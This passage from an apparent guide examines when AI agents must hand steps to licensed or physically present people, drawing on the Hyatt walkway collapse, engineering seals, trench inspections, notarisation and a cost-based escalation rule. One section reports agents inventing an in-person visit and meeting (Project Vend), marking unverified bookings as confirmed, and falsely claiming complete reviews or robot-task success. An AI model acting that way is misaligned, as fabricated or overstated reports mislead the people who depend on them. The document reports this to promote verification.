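In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through a beam in the upper walkway and down to a beam in the lower one. A nut and washer under each beam held it up. During construction the fabricator, Havens Steel Company, proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones because of problems in making the original arrangement. One rod would run from the roof to the upper beam. The other would start at the upper beam, four inches further in, and hold up the lower walkway. The change gave the lower walkway's weight a different path to the roof:

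- **One rod:** lower beam → continuous rod → roof.
- **Two rods:** lower beam → lower rod → upper beam → nut under the upper beam → upper rod → roof.

With two rods, the nut under the upper beam had to carry both walkways instead of only the upper one, as if the lower of two people hanging from a rope had let go and grabbed the other's legs. This doubled the load on the upper connection, although the total load on the roof stayed the same.

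The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives figures for the change, in kips (1 kip equals 1,000 pounds of force).

| For each connection on the fourth-floor walkway | One rod | Two rods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Load the design had to allow for | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Minimum ultimate strength expected under the building code | 33.9 | 68 |
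| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 | 18.6 |

The expected strength is the design load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.67. The original connection had only about 60% of that strength, and the change reduced this to about 27%. The investigators estimated that the most heavily loaded connection was carrying 21.4 kips when the walkways fell, including 18.9 kips from the weight of the structure. That connection could barely hold up the empty walkways. With the original rods, the connections would still have violated the code, but the investigators concluded that they could have carried the load that evening.

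Anyone who traced the load could have found the doubling by adding the weight of one walkway to that of the other. The connection's strength was harder to calculate. The standard manual of steel connections did not cover this type, and the Bureau concluded that nobody could be reasonably certain how much it could bear without tests or a validated model. But an engineer who noticed the doubling would have had an obvious reason to investigate further.

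Several people came close to making that check. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988) describes how the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, approved the two rods without the necessary calculations. An architect asked him whether the new arrangement was sound, and he said it was. A technician at Duncan's firm, checking the fabricator's detailed drawings, asked about the rods' strength and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

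The original drawings had already caused confusion about who was designing the connections. Duncan testified that he expected Havens to do it, while Havens understood from the drawings that Duncan already had. The final drawings also left out some of the load information in Duncan's preliminary sketches. Duncan's superior, Jack Gillum, sealed them without reviewing the relevant sheet or checking that someone else had. After part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. The engineers reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory, although they had checked only the roof steel.

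The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocation of both engineers' certificates and the firm's, though it reversed one misconduct finding against Gillum that the complaint had not charged. Smith wrote that a structural engineer has a duty to determine that the plans he "designs or approves will provide structural safety". Duncan could not delegate that responsibility, even if engineers customarily left some connections to fabricators. Gillum argued that he could not be responsible for drawings by a fabricator's employees whom he had no authority to direct. The court replied that his seal, without a written disclaimer, made him responsible for the whole engineering project. It also held that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had not collapsed, because the breach was complete once their design went into the building with their approval.

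An engineer who seals plans containing an agent's calculations would be in much the same position as Gillum. In Kansas City, an agent could have added the two loads and warned Duncan about the result, but Duncan had already dismissed the technician's question. The person responsible for the change did not check it properly. If an agent in the technician's place had accepted "basically the same" as an answer, its arithmetic would not have helped much. An agent in that position should ask for the engineer's calculation and hold the drawing until it has one.

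### What engineering boards say about AI

NCEES Position Statement 6.10, adopted in 2025, describes AI as a tool to assist professional judgement and holds licensed professionals responsible for decisions made with it. They must independently check AI output before using it, and should be able to trace a result to its methods, data and assumptions. NCEES also asks state boards to develop their own specific rules.

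A national position statement does not have the force of state law. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter sent to licensees on 23 January, gives the full text of one such statement but notes that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule. The board circulated the statement because it had noticed a national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. An agent should therefore not cite the statement as an Idaho legal requirement, though an engineer there must still follow the state's existing rules on sealing.

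In July 2025 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which apply the state's rule on responsible charge to AI. The engineer must oversee all data inputs, review both work in progress and the final product, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. This appears to allow the use of conventional engineering software, and it does not require the engineer to repeat every calculation. The engineer should keep records of inputs, outputs and checks to show that they had responsible charge.

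Tripp (2024) explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that until May 2024, North Carolina engineers could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees. The old wording would have been hard to apply to an outside company's agent.

Texas requires less than North Carolina. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) permits AI as a tool if the engineer reviews the output for completeness and accuracy. It does not address reproducing the output without AI, and the board decided its existing rules were adequate. A firm that works in both states would be wise to build its agent around North Carolina's requirements, since the records would also help a Texas engineer review the work.

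The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) suggests that the rest of the industry agrees that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. The institute, which studies the engineering business, interviewed 21 people, including engineers, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials, and every group held this view. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it cannot show how common the view is. The agreement is still informative, because insurers and technology companies might have preferred a different answer from the one licensing officials gave.

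### Signs that a task needs an engineer

The recipient is often the easiest sign that a document needs a seal. If a task ends with an upload to a city's permit portal, the agent should find out at the start which documents need a seal and who will be in responsible charge. Alabama requires a seal on final engineering documents presented to a client as well as those presented to a public agency, so an agent that emails "final calculations" to a building owner may have reached the boundary without contacting the city.

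Any change to sealed work is another sign that a task needs an engineer, however small or convenient the change looks. The Hyatt change began as a way to solve a fabrication problem. ACEC's *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance* explains that an engineer who only revises another's sealed plans in North Carolina must identify the changes, then sign, seal and date them. An agent can check the source document for a seal and compare versions automatically. If it finds a substantive engineering change, it should send the change to the responsible engineer, even if the change is labelled a substitution or a drafting correction.

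The agent also has to consider what the part does. The court in *Duncan* distinguished simple steel connections, which non-engineers could design by following a standard manual, from those that required engineering expertise because of unusual or concentrated loads. It also noted that the walkway connections were non-redundant, so if one failed, the structure would collapse. An agent can ask whether a published table covers the exact case, and whether other parts would carry the load if this one failed. If either answer is no, there is a strong reason to involve an engineer. The part may still need a seal if both answers are yes, because the court held the structural engineer responsible for every connection. The same caution applies to other safety features, such as those missing from Engineer A's plans.

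State laws exempt some engineering work from licensing requirements, as NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* confirms while objecting to the exemptions. Missouri's law, for example, exempted certain employees of manufacturers. An agent that asks for a seal on every load calculation in a factory would therefore often escalate unnecessarily, though it should check the local exemption before relying on it.

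A project's licensed engineer may also be the wrong one for a particular step. *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), training material from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT), tells engineers that they must refer work outside their competence to someone qualified in that discipline. If a structural engineer's project needs a fire alarm system, the agent should not assume that the same person can seal both designs. It should also check which state the project is in because, as NSPE notes, a licence in one state does not confer one in another.

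Capable agents make it easier for engineers to take on work outside their competence. NSPE's ethics board recalls an earlier case in which an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as making design as easy as clicking a mouse, even for someone who had never designed a highway. The engineer began offering design and construction services without experience in the field, which the board judged unethical. An agent can produce much more convincing highway plans than a 1990s CD-ROM, but using one does not make the engineer competent to judge them. Texas and North Carolina both advise engineers not to use AI on projects where they lack established competence.

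### What the agent can still do

An agent can still do most of the work. CSI (2024), a professional body for construction specifiers, notes that purely computer-aided drafting often falls outside the legal definition of engineering and need not be done under responsible charge. An agent can turn an engineer's marked-up sketch into a clean drawing without making an engineering decision. But if it chooses between one rod and two while doing so, it has moved from drafting into design.

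An agent can also calculate loads, compare design options and search the building code, as long as an engineer directs the work and can change it. For the Alabama canopy, the agent might first ask the engineer to settle the wind load and the type of support. It could then prepare two designs, show the calculations for each and wait for the engineer to choose. Every draft should carry the preliminary notice. The final package should include the inputs, the assumptions, the code provisions used and a list of everything that changed after the engineer's last review, so that the engineer can examine more than the drawings.

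Checking may be the agent's most useful contribution. It can trace every load to the ground, compare a fabricator's drawings with the sealed set and report missing calculations. It can do this without a licence, provided nobody treats its report as approval. Some questions depend on how the contractor actually built the structure, which someone on site has to establish.

### Whether the seal is a formality

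If an agent designs the canopy and checks it better than the engineer could, the seal may in some offices be just a formality that the owner has to pay for. But an engineer who treats it that way is breaking the rules that give the seal its value. NSPE uses the term "plan-stamping" for sealing drawings without full responsibility for the design, and considers it unethical. Missouri's law at the time of the Hyatt case made it a misdemeanour for engineers to seal plans that neither they nor people under their immediate personal supervision had prepared.

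Still, a seal does not prove that anyone checked the work. Gillum sealed a sheet that he had not reviewed, and the board revoked his certificate only after people had died. The threat of losing a licence gives an engineer a reason to refuse a bad design, but it evidently did not work in Kansas City. That threat could weaken if firms use agents to produce more drawings than their engineers can properly examine. Those firms would need to slow the agents down or hire more engineers.

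The rules may eventually change. Under the law applied in *Duncan*, the project engineer remained responsible for the connections even if a fabricator's unlicensed staff had designed them. The court said Missouri's legislature could allow engineers to rely on connections designed by a fabricator. A legislature could make a similar choice about agents, but it would then have to decide who answers for an agent's errors in place of the engineer.

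## Facts that someone must check on the spot

An agent cannot tell from a set of drawings whether the builders followed them. *On-site verification* means establishing a fact by having someone observe it in person.

A task may need a person on the spot for three reasons: to observe something that no record shows, to act on what they find, or to satisfy a rule that requires their attendance however good the records are. An agent should work out which reasons apply before it looks for a substitute, because a camera can sometimes replace an observer but cannot pull a worker out of a trench.

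### A trench on a building site

All three reasons apply to excavations in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Specific Excavation Requirements* (29 CFR 1926.651) requires a "competent person" to inspect trenches every day that workers are likely to be exposed to them. That person looks for signs of a possible cave-in, failing supports, dangerous air and other hazards. They must inspect before work starts, as needed during the shift, and after every rainstorm or other event that increases the danger.

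Trench conditions can change after an inspection, so yesterday afternoon's report does not show what overnight rain did to the walls. The competent person must also handle the soil to classify it, because OSHA requires at least one visual and one manual test. The classification helps determine what protection the trench needs.

Under OSHA's definition, the competent person must be able to identify existing and predictable hazards and must also have "authorization to take prompt corrective measures to eliminate them". If they find signs of danger, exposed workers have to leave until the trench is safe. OSHA's *Trenches and Excavations » Competent Person* lists ordering workers out as one of the jobs that require a competent person, along with monitoring pumps and judging whether damaged supports are still usable. Oregon OSHA, the state's safety agency, adds that an employee who is trained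 to spot hazards but has no authority to correct them is not a competent person. An agent that notices a crack on a camera feed is in much the same position as that employee. It should raise the alarm at once, but someone else has to get the workers out.

The rule requires a competent person to inspect the trench, even if cameras and sensors show everything an inspector could see. It does not explicitly require that person to stand beside the trench, but the manual soil test is hard to do from anywhere else. In a letter to a contractor in Los Alamos, OSHA (1992) explained that the competent person may leave the site periodically, and that conditions at each site determine whether someone has to be there all the time.

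An agent can still help by watching the rain gauge, requesting a new inspection after a storm and holding back the day's work order until the inspection record arrives. It can also skip the request when nobody is likely to go near the trench, since the rule does not require an inspection then.

### When a video link is enough

Notarisation shows that institutions can relax a requirement to be present. A notary is an official who checks who is signing a document and certifies the signature, and for centuries notaries had to meet the signer in person. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on notaries, *AB 1977 (Irwin)* (2026), Virginia became the first US state to allow online notarisation in 2011, and by 2023, 45 states and Washington, D.C. had authorised it by law or emergency order.

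In Washington state, a person can now "appear personally" before a notary in two ways, according to the Washington State Legislature's *WSR 21-02-067* (2021). They can be close enough to see, hear and talk to the notary and hand over identification. For remote notarial acts, they can be somewhere else, if the two can see, hear and communicate with each other through technology. From January 2027, the state will let a notary certify a distant signer's acknowledgment of a signature on a paper document. The National Notary Association's *WA House Bill 2158* explains that the paper must be in front of the notary, and that the signer must see and identify it during the recorded call.

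California approved online notarisation in 2023, but its own notaries cannot offer it until the state finishes a technology project, due by 2030. Californians have been able to use online notaries in other states, because California recognises their work. An agent that checked only whether Californian notaries work online could send someone on an unnecessary trip to a notary. The agent should also ask the document's recipient, since a bank may require more than the law does.

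States attach conditions to notarization by video. California will require continuous live audio and video, a stored recording, and a $25,000 bond from online notaries, compared with $15,000 from those who only meet signers in person. Even where signers need not be physically present, they must still appear on the call and be identified, so an agent cannot attend in their place.

Video suits notarisation because the notary mainly needs to learn about a person, who can answer questions and hold things up to a camera. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee questions how long a video appearance can count as equivalent to meeting in person, because software can already put another person's face on a caller in Zoom or Teams. An agent should look up the current rule for each kind of document, since presence requirements may tighten as well as loosen.

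### A test for facts nobody may have observed

For most facts that an agent handles, no rule requires anyone to inspect them. A property manager's AI agent may need to know whether a flat is empty, or whether a roofer has finished a repair. Before it states such a fact, it should ask whether anyone has observed it, when they did, and whether the records would look the same if it were false.

A roofer's invoice does not show that anyone has looked at the roof, because the office can send one from a list of scheduled jobs. The age of an observation matters more for some facts than for others. A floor plan can stay accurate for decades, while a trench inspection may be out of date within hours. Agents are most likely to skip the question of whether the same file could exist for an unfinished job, because a complete file gives them no obvious reason to ask it.

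An illustrative case with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 90% of roof repairs are finished by the agreed date, so the agent starts with a 90% chance that this one is. The file contains an invoice and a photo. Both exist for 98% of finished jobs, but also for 60% of unfinished ones, perhaps because roofers bill early or photograph the half they have completed. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of evidence, the chance that the repair is finished becomes:

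(0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.94

The agent then sends someone to look at the repair. These visitors correctly report 99% of finished jobs as complete, but they also mistakenly report 5% of unfinished jobs as complete.

| Repairs remaining | Finished | Unfinished | Chance of being finished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All repairs | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Invoice and photo on file | 882 | 60 | 94% |
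| Visitor also reports completion | 873 | 3 | 99.7% |

The invoice and photo raise the chance that the repair is finished by only about four percentage points, because they are almost as easy to get when the job is unfinished. An agent that treated them as proof would wrongly report 60 of these repairs as finished. The visit prevents 57 of those errors. If the visitor reports that the work is not done, the chance that it is finished falls to about 13%, even with the invoice and photo.

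An agent would learn much more from a missing invoice or photo than from one that is present. Only 18 finished jobs lack an invoice or photo, compared with 40 unfinished ones, so missing paperwork cuts the chance that a job is finished to 31%.

The calculation assumes that the visitor's mistakes are independent of the paperwork. If the agent forwards the invoice first and the visitor, expecting a finished roof, only glances up from the pavement, the visit provides weaker evidence. The visitor can also confirm only what is visible, and new tiles may cover a membrane that the roofer never replaced.

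Better records can sometimes give the agent most of the certainty that a visit would. For example, the agent might ask the roofer for a photo taken today that shows the repaired section beside the chimney. If the roofer could supply this for 98% of finished jobs but only 10% of unfinished ones, receiving the photo would raise the chance that the job is finished from 90% to almost 99%. Whether 94% or 99% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the next section covers.

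### What can replace a visit

US mortgage rules show how an institution decides which parts of a visit it can do without. A lender needs to know what a home is worth and whether it is in reasonable condition. Traditionally, one appraiser visited the home and then estimated its value. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, now lets lenders split that work for some loans.

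In a hybrid appraisal, the appraiser can work from information that someone else collected at the home. Fannie Mae's *B4-1.2-03, Hybrid Appraisals* (2025) mentions estate agents and insurance inspectors as possible collectors. The lender remains responsible for checking that the property description is accurate. Fannie Mae's *B4-1.4-11, Value Acceptance + Property Data* (2025) describes a second option that requires no appraisal. Fannie Mae accepts the lender's own estimate of the value, but a collector must still inspect the home in person, inside and out, and send back photos and a floor plan.

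The collector needs no appraiser's licence, but the lender must make sure that collectors have had training, pass a yearly background check and have no stake in the loan. An app guides them through the house, and they must report safety and structural problems. Fannie Mae does not offer the option for some homes, including manufactured homes and those worth $1 million or more. If the photos suggest a failing foundation, the lender may need a report from a qualified professional. An agent handling the loan should therefore plan for the possibility that the visit will lead to a further step that requires a qualification.

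A collector can miss things too. The inspection is visual, so the collector may see a stain on the ceiling but not the leak behind it. Fannie Mae accepts the data for 12 months, and a pipe can burst in that time. The effective date of a hybrid appraisal is the day the appraiser settled on a value, which may be well after the visit. An agent should therefore judge the age of the facts by the collection date, which Fannie Mae requires the appraiser to enter separately. It should also read "no structural problems reported" as meaning that a trained person saw none on the day, not that there are none.

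Other substitutes for a site visit have their own weaknesses. Live video lets an expert elsewhere ask the person on site to move closer or open a hatch. But the person holding the phone chooses what to show, so a roofer can hide an unrepaired corner without faking any footage.

A sensor can monitor a site overnight, when a daily visitor is away, but it measures only one quantity at one point. A moisture probe may read dry while the trench wall three metres away is cracking. If the probe breaks and its software keeps repeating the last value, conditions will appear stable. Before relying on a sensor, an agent should check when it last sent a new measurement.

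Satellite images are useful for checking large, visible facts, such as whether a building exists or a tarpaulin still covers half the roof. They show little detail of how the roof is fixed and can't show the rooms inside. The image may also predate the repair, because a map service can display an old image on a page that loaded today. Unless the agent can find the capture date, it does not know when the roof looked that way.

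All these substitutes provide only observations. When a task needs someone to act, as at the trench, the agent still has to reach a person who can. Later sections cover the questions of authority and trust that arise when an agent arranges for someone to go.

### Agents that report what they have not seen

A sensible test does not help if the agent invents the observation. In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on 31 March the agent, nicknamed Claudius, described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address, to sign a contract in person. On the morning of 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself,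 wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

When employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Claudius then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and then returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

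The shopkeeper's instructions already stated that it was a digital agent, that people at Andon Labs could inspect the machine for it, and that it could ask them questions for free. Telling an agent that it has no body and giving it a way to reach people who do is evidently not enough to stop it from falsely claiming to be physically present. The invented meeting is also worrying for anyone who relies on an agent's notes, because a record of a real meeting would look much the same.

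This was one episode with a model that is now old. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up on the experiment's second phase, describes no repeat after the company switched to newer models. However, Claudius still accepted other people's unverified claims. It believed an employee who said, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer.

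More recent research has found less colourful false claims that are harder to spot. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights through a website. The agent said it could see the reservation details page, but it had not taken the snapshot it needed to see it. It then added two flights to the user's real calendar, marked them as confirmed, and reported that the booking was complete. Anyone who later checked the calendar would have found what looked like evidence of a booking, though nobody had verified it.

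*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overclaim when they review files. Twelve models were given five tasks, such as auditing a billing service, and each agent's final report was compared with the log of what it had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it, yet agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in about a fifth it admitted the review was incomplete.

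Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment with six models, making agents delegate part of the work to other agents improved coverage. But when those reviews were still incomplete, at least 83% of each model's reports did not disclose it. More capable models were no more likely to disclose gaps. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates should not be applied to all agent work.

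There is also some evidence from physical tasks. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that write code to control robots and then judge from camera images, contact feedback and the robot's state whether the task succeeded. The agent built on a model called Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts. Two systems built on Anthropic's Opus models did so in 34.2% and 26.8%. Even with a camera at the trench or the roof, someone would still need to check what an agent concludes from the images.

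*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents operating simulated personal apps and used a database to check whether they had completed the task. Among agent designs that explicitly announce when they are done, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of completion. These false claims were more common on easier tasks, because agents looked around briefly, changed nothing and declared the work finished.

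A truthful report can still omit most of an agent's work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that an agent's closing report mentioned only about one in eleven of its actions. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. If a plan includes "confirm that the roof is repaired", a reader should therefore not treat the same words in the report as evidence that the agent confirmed it.

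Developers can catch many of these errors by comparing the report with the tool log, as Smyth and colleagues recommend. The log can show whether the agent opened the roofer's portal, but not whether the information there was correct. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) similarly separates what a user must trust when an agent reports three emails about a deadline: that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three messages, and that the messages were about the deadline. For a claim about a place, the user must also trust whoever entered the information, who may never have been there.

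An agent should attach the observer, the date and the method to any claim about a place. For example, instead of telling a property manager "The roof is repaired", which gives her nothing to check, it should write "The roofer's portal listed the repair as complete on 3 June, and nobody independent has inspected it". She then knows what has been reported and what a visit would add. If a form asks for an inspection date and no inspection took place, the agent should leave the field blank and say why.

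## Deciding whether to proceed, prepare, ask or stop

An agent that honestly leaves an unknown inspection date blank still has to decide what to do next. It has four options. It can *proceed* and take the step itself. It can *prepare a draft and hold*, doing the work that leads up to a reserved step and leaving the step itself to the right person. It can *ask the principal* for a preference, fact or permission that only the principal can give. Or it can *stop* work on that part of the task until someone suitable has done what the next step depends on.

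The agent can decide whether to proceed, prepare, ask or stop in two stages. It first checks *gates*, which are rules that require escalation however confident the agent is. If no gate applies, it uses a *threshold rule*, which requires escalation when the expected harm from an error exceeds the burden of asking. Because the threshold rule depends on the agent's confidence, checking gates first prevents a confident agent from using that rule to justify taking a step reserved for a human.

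### Gates come first

Before any step that will affect someone outside the conversation, the agent should ask four questions:

1. Does a law, a contract or an institution's procedure name who must do this?
2. Would the same words have a different effect if they came from another person?
3. Must someone answer for the result by name?
4. Does the step rest on a fact that nobody has observed?

If the answer to any of them is yes, the agent needs a person, and it can usually tell from the question which one. For example, if a rule names a notary, the agent needs a notary. Asking whether the words would have a different effect helps when the agent has not found a rule. "The beam is adequate" is only an opinion in an agent's email but a certification above an engineer's seal, so the agent should suspect that a rule exists and look for it.

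Almost every task depends on something nobody has checked today, so the question about unobserved facts should be a gate only where a rule requires an inspection or where someone could get hurt if the fact turned out to be false. In other cases, the agent can estimate how likely the fact is to be true and use the threshold rule.

When one step of a task requires a credentialed or physically present human, an agent can still work on the rest. For example, an agent that cannot submit a set of plans can still collect the measurements for them.

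*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates hard rules, which block an action or send it to a person, from soft rules, which only feed into a wider judgement of risk. One of its hard rules escalates payments above a set amount. This rule has the form of a gate because it applies regardless of the agent's confidence, but it depends on the size of the payment rather than on who has to make it.

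Developers can build some of these checks into the software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this for higher-risk actions because an access control is more reliable than an instruction in a prompt. For example, a tool that submits building plans could reject any structural drawing without an engineer's seal. Such checks do not work for advice that an agent gives in the middle of a paragraph, so there the model has to apply the four questions itself.

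### The threshold rule

Suppose a company lets its agent order custom-made parts, which the supplier will not take back. No gate applies, because the company has authorised these orders and no rule reserves them for anyone. The agent has to decide whether a colleague should check an order before it goes out. That depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the order is right
- L, the loss if it is wrong
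- r, the share of errors that the reviewer would catch
- C, the cost of the review, including any delay

If the agent proceeds alone, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If a colleague reviews the order, some errors still get through, and the company also pays for the review, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L + C. Review is the cheaper option when:

(1 − p) × L > (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L + C

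Subtracting the errors that get through either way leaves the threshold rule:

**(1 − p) × L × r > C**

The left side is the loss the review is expected to prevent. Suppose a wrong order costs $50,000, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and the review costs $400.

| Chance the order is right | Expected loss without review | Loss the review prevents | Cost of review | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
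| 98% | $1,000 | $800 | $400 | Escalate |
| 99.5% | $250 | $200 | $400 | Proceed |

The two options cost the same when p = 1 − C / (r × L), which here is 99%. The same calculation applies to the roof repair in the previous section. If a visit costs $60, a 94% chance that the repair is finished is enough to skip the visit only when a mistake would cost less than about $1,000.

The derivation assumes that reviewers introduce no errors and that a caught error costs nothing to fix. It also treats r as specific to a particular reviewer. A busy colleague who glances at the order might catch only 30% of errors. At p = 98% the review would then prevent $300 of losses, less than it costs, so the rule would favour proceeding even though the order is no safer. Because the rule compares only proceeding with asking that reviewer, the agent should look for a better one. If the order is worth less to the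 company than the $1,000 it can expect to lose, the agent should not place it.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a special case of the rule above, in which the reviewer is perfect. The agent escalates when its chance of being right falls below one minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. Once the agent has finished its own work, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − C / L, where q is the chance that the stronger model gets the task right. If q is 80% and the other numbers stay the same, the cut-off is 79.2%, so an agent that is 98% sure would keep the task. The result differs so much because the stronger model replaces the agent's answer, whereas a reviewer only checks it. Anyone who redoes the work needs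 to be better at it than the agent, but a reviewer can be worth asking even if they are worse at it.

Shaikh's full rule also counts the work the agent has left. The more work remains, the more an early handover saves. But the agent may learn whether it is likely to succeed by continuing for a while, so handing over at the first doubt can be a mistake.

In all these rules, p is the least reliable number because it often comes from the agent itself. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 98% of the time when it puts its chances at 98%. Shaikh proves that poor calibration limits how well the rule can work, and concludes that improving calibration matters more than refining the rule. The worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong. In the parts example, an agent that reports 99.5% but is right only 98% of the time will skip the review. The company then loses an expected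 $1,000 per order, compared with a total cost of $600 with the review.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. The models also differed in how confident they had to be before acting, and size did not predict this threshold. The larger of two Qwen models was more cautious than the smaller, but the larger of two GPT-5 models was less cautious. Newer models have since replaced all eight, but builders still cannot assume that an upgrade will leave an agent's caution unchanged. Estimating p from the agent's record on similar tasks is safer than asking the agent how confident it is.

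### Why no level of confidence replaces a seal

As p approaches 1, the left side of the threshold rule approaches zero, so if a review costs anything, the rule favours proceeding above some level of confidence. Higher stakes only raise that level. If the loss were $10 million instead of $50,000, the agent would still proceed once it was more than 99.995% sure.

If a city requires an engineer's seal on structural plans, it can reject unsealed plans even if they are correct, so an agent's confidence in the plans does not remove the need for a seal.

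Treating the engineer's seal as a gate prevents the agent from weighing the penalty for omitting it against the engineer's fee. Adding a term to the formula does not. If M is the cost of submitting plans without a seal, then proceeding costs M + (1 − p) × L, which correctly keeps M even when p is 1 but could lead the agent to compare M with the fee. If the likely penalty is $500 and the engineer charges $1,500, the agent would leave out the engineer. Part of the risk would then fall on people who live under the beam, whose safety was never included in the owner's costs.

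Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats a short list of absolute prohibitions in the same way, as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions" that the model should not weigh against other considerations. They cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so they resemble an engineer's seal only in form. Anthropic prefers judgement to fixed rules for most decisions, which is also a reason to keep the list of gates short.

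### How published rules compare

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook on building agents, gives a formula that comes close to combining gates with a threshold. The agent escalates if its chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. Any one of these is enough, so even a confident agent has to ask before it does something irreversible.

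The formula does not account for who must take the step. An agent that uploads unsealed structural plans to a city's website may be confident, can usually withdraw the upload and spends almost nothing, so it would pass all three tests. Roitman's accompanying text also recommends escalating when a task falls outside the agent's scope or triggers a safety rule, and a developer could add reserved steps to those conditions. In other cases, the formula leads to too much escalation. Roitman counts sending an email as irreversible, so an agent seeking quotes from five builders would need approval to email them.

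IMDA's framework suggests human approval for irreversible actions, high-stakes actions and any others that users choose. Its high-stakes group includes final decisions in healthcare or law and "actions that may trigger liability", which covers much of what the accountability question is meant to catch. It also adds a check for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, which can catch problems that nobody thought to write a gate for. IMDA wants reviewers to have the expertise to judge what they approve, but an expert may not hold a licence, so an agent would still have to check whether the approver has standing.

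*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses more directly the question of who must act. Its framework lets an agent call on people much as it calls on software, for one of three reasons. The person may have a capability the agent lacks, such as creativity or the ability to act in the physical world. They may have information, such as a private preference. Or they may have authority, for decisions that need a human to take responsibility or give permission.

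The distinction between capability and authority resembles the one between skill and standing. But the framework groups taking responsibility with giving permission, and different people may be entitled to do each. A homeowner can permit an agent to spend her money, but that does not qualify her to take an engineer's responsibility for a beam.

Tang and colleagues' system used a self-report questionnaire to learn what each person could contribute. This was reasonable for their study, in which 32 participants planned trips or wrote stories with an agent, but such a questionnaire would not be enough for an agent that needed a licensed engineer.

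*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a different problem, in which an agent lacks information that may or may not be in the records. The agent can search for it or ask a person who is only sometimes available. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. When the agent has no other work to do, the best policy sets two thresholds on the number of failed searches, one for asking and one for giving up the search while waiting for an answer.

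In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the information is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The next search's chance of success falls from 30% at the start to about 2% after five failures. An agent that has already asked should keep searching until five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on how disruptive it is to interrupt the person. If an interruption is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is as bad as sixty periods of delay, the agent should ask only after six failed searches.

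The model also shows that an agent may do better to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits for a reply, and to search first if it has none.

Wang and colleagues' model allows for information that only the person can supply, and a reserved step is similar. An agent can't find an engineer's signature for this year by searching old files, so it should contact her as soon as it knows it needs her.

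### Removing an interior wall

A homeowner in Santa Clara, California, asks her agent to have the wall between her kitchen and living room removed. The house is wood-framed and has two storeys.

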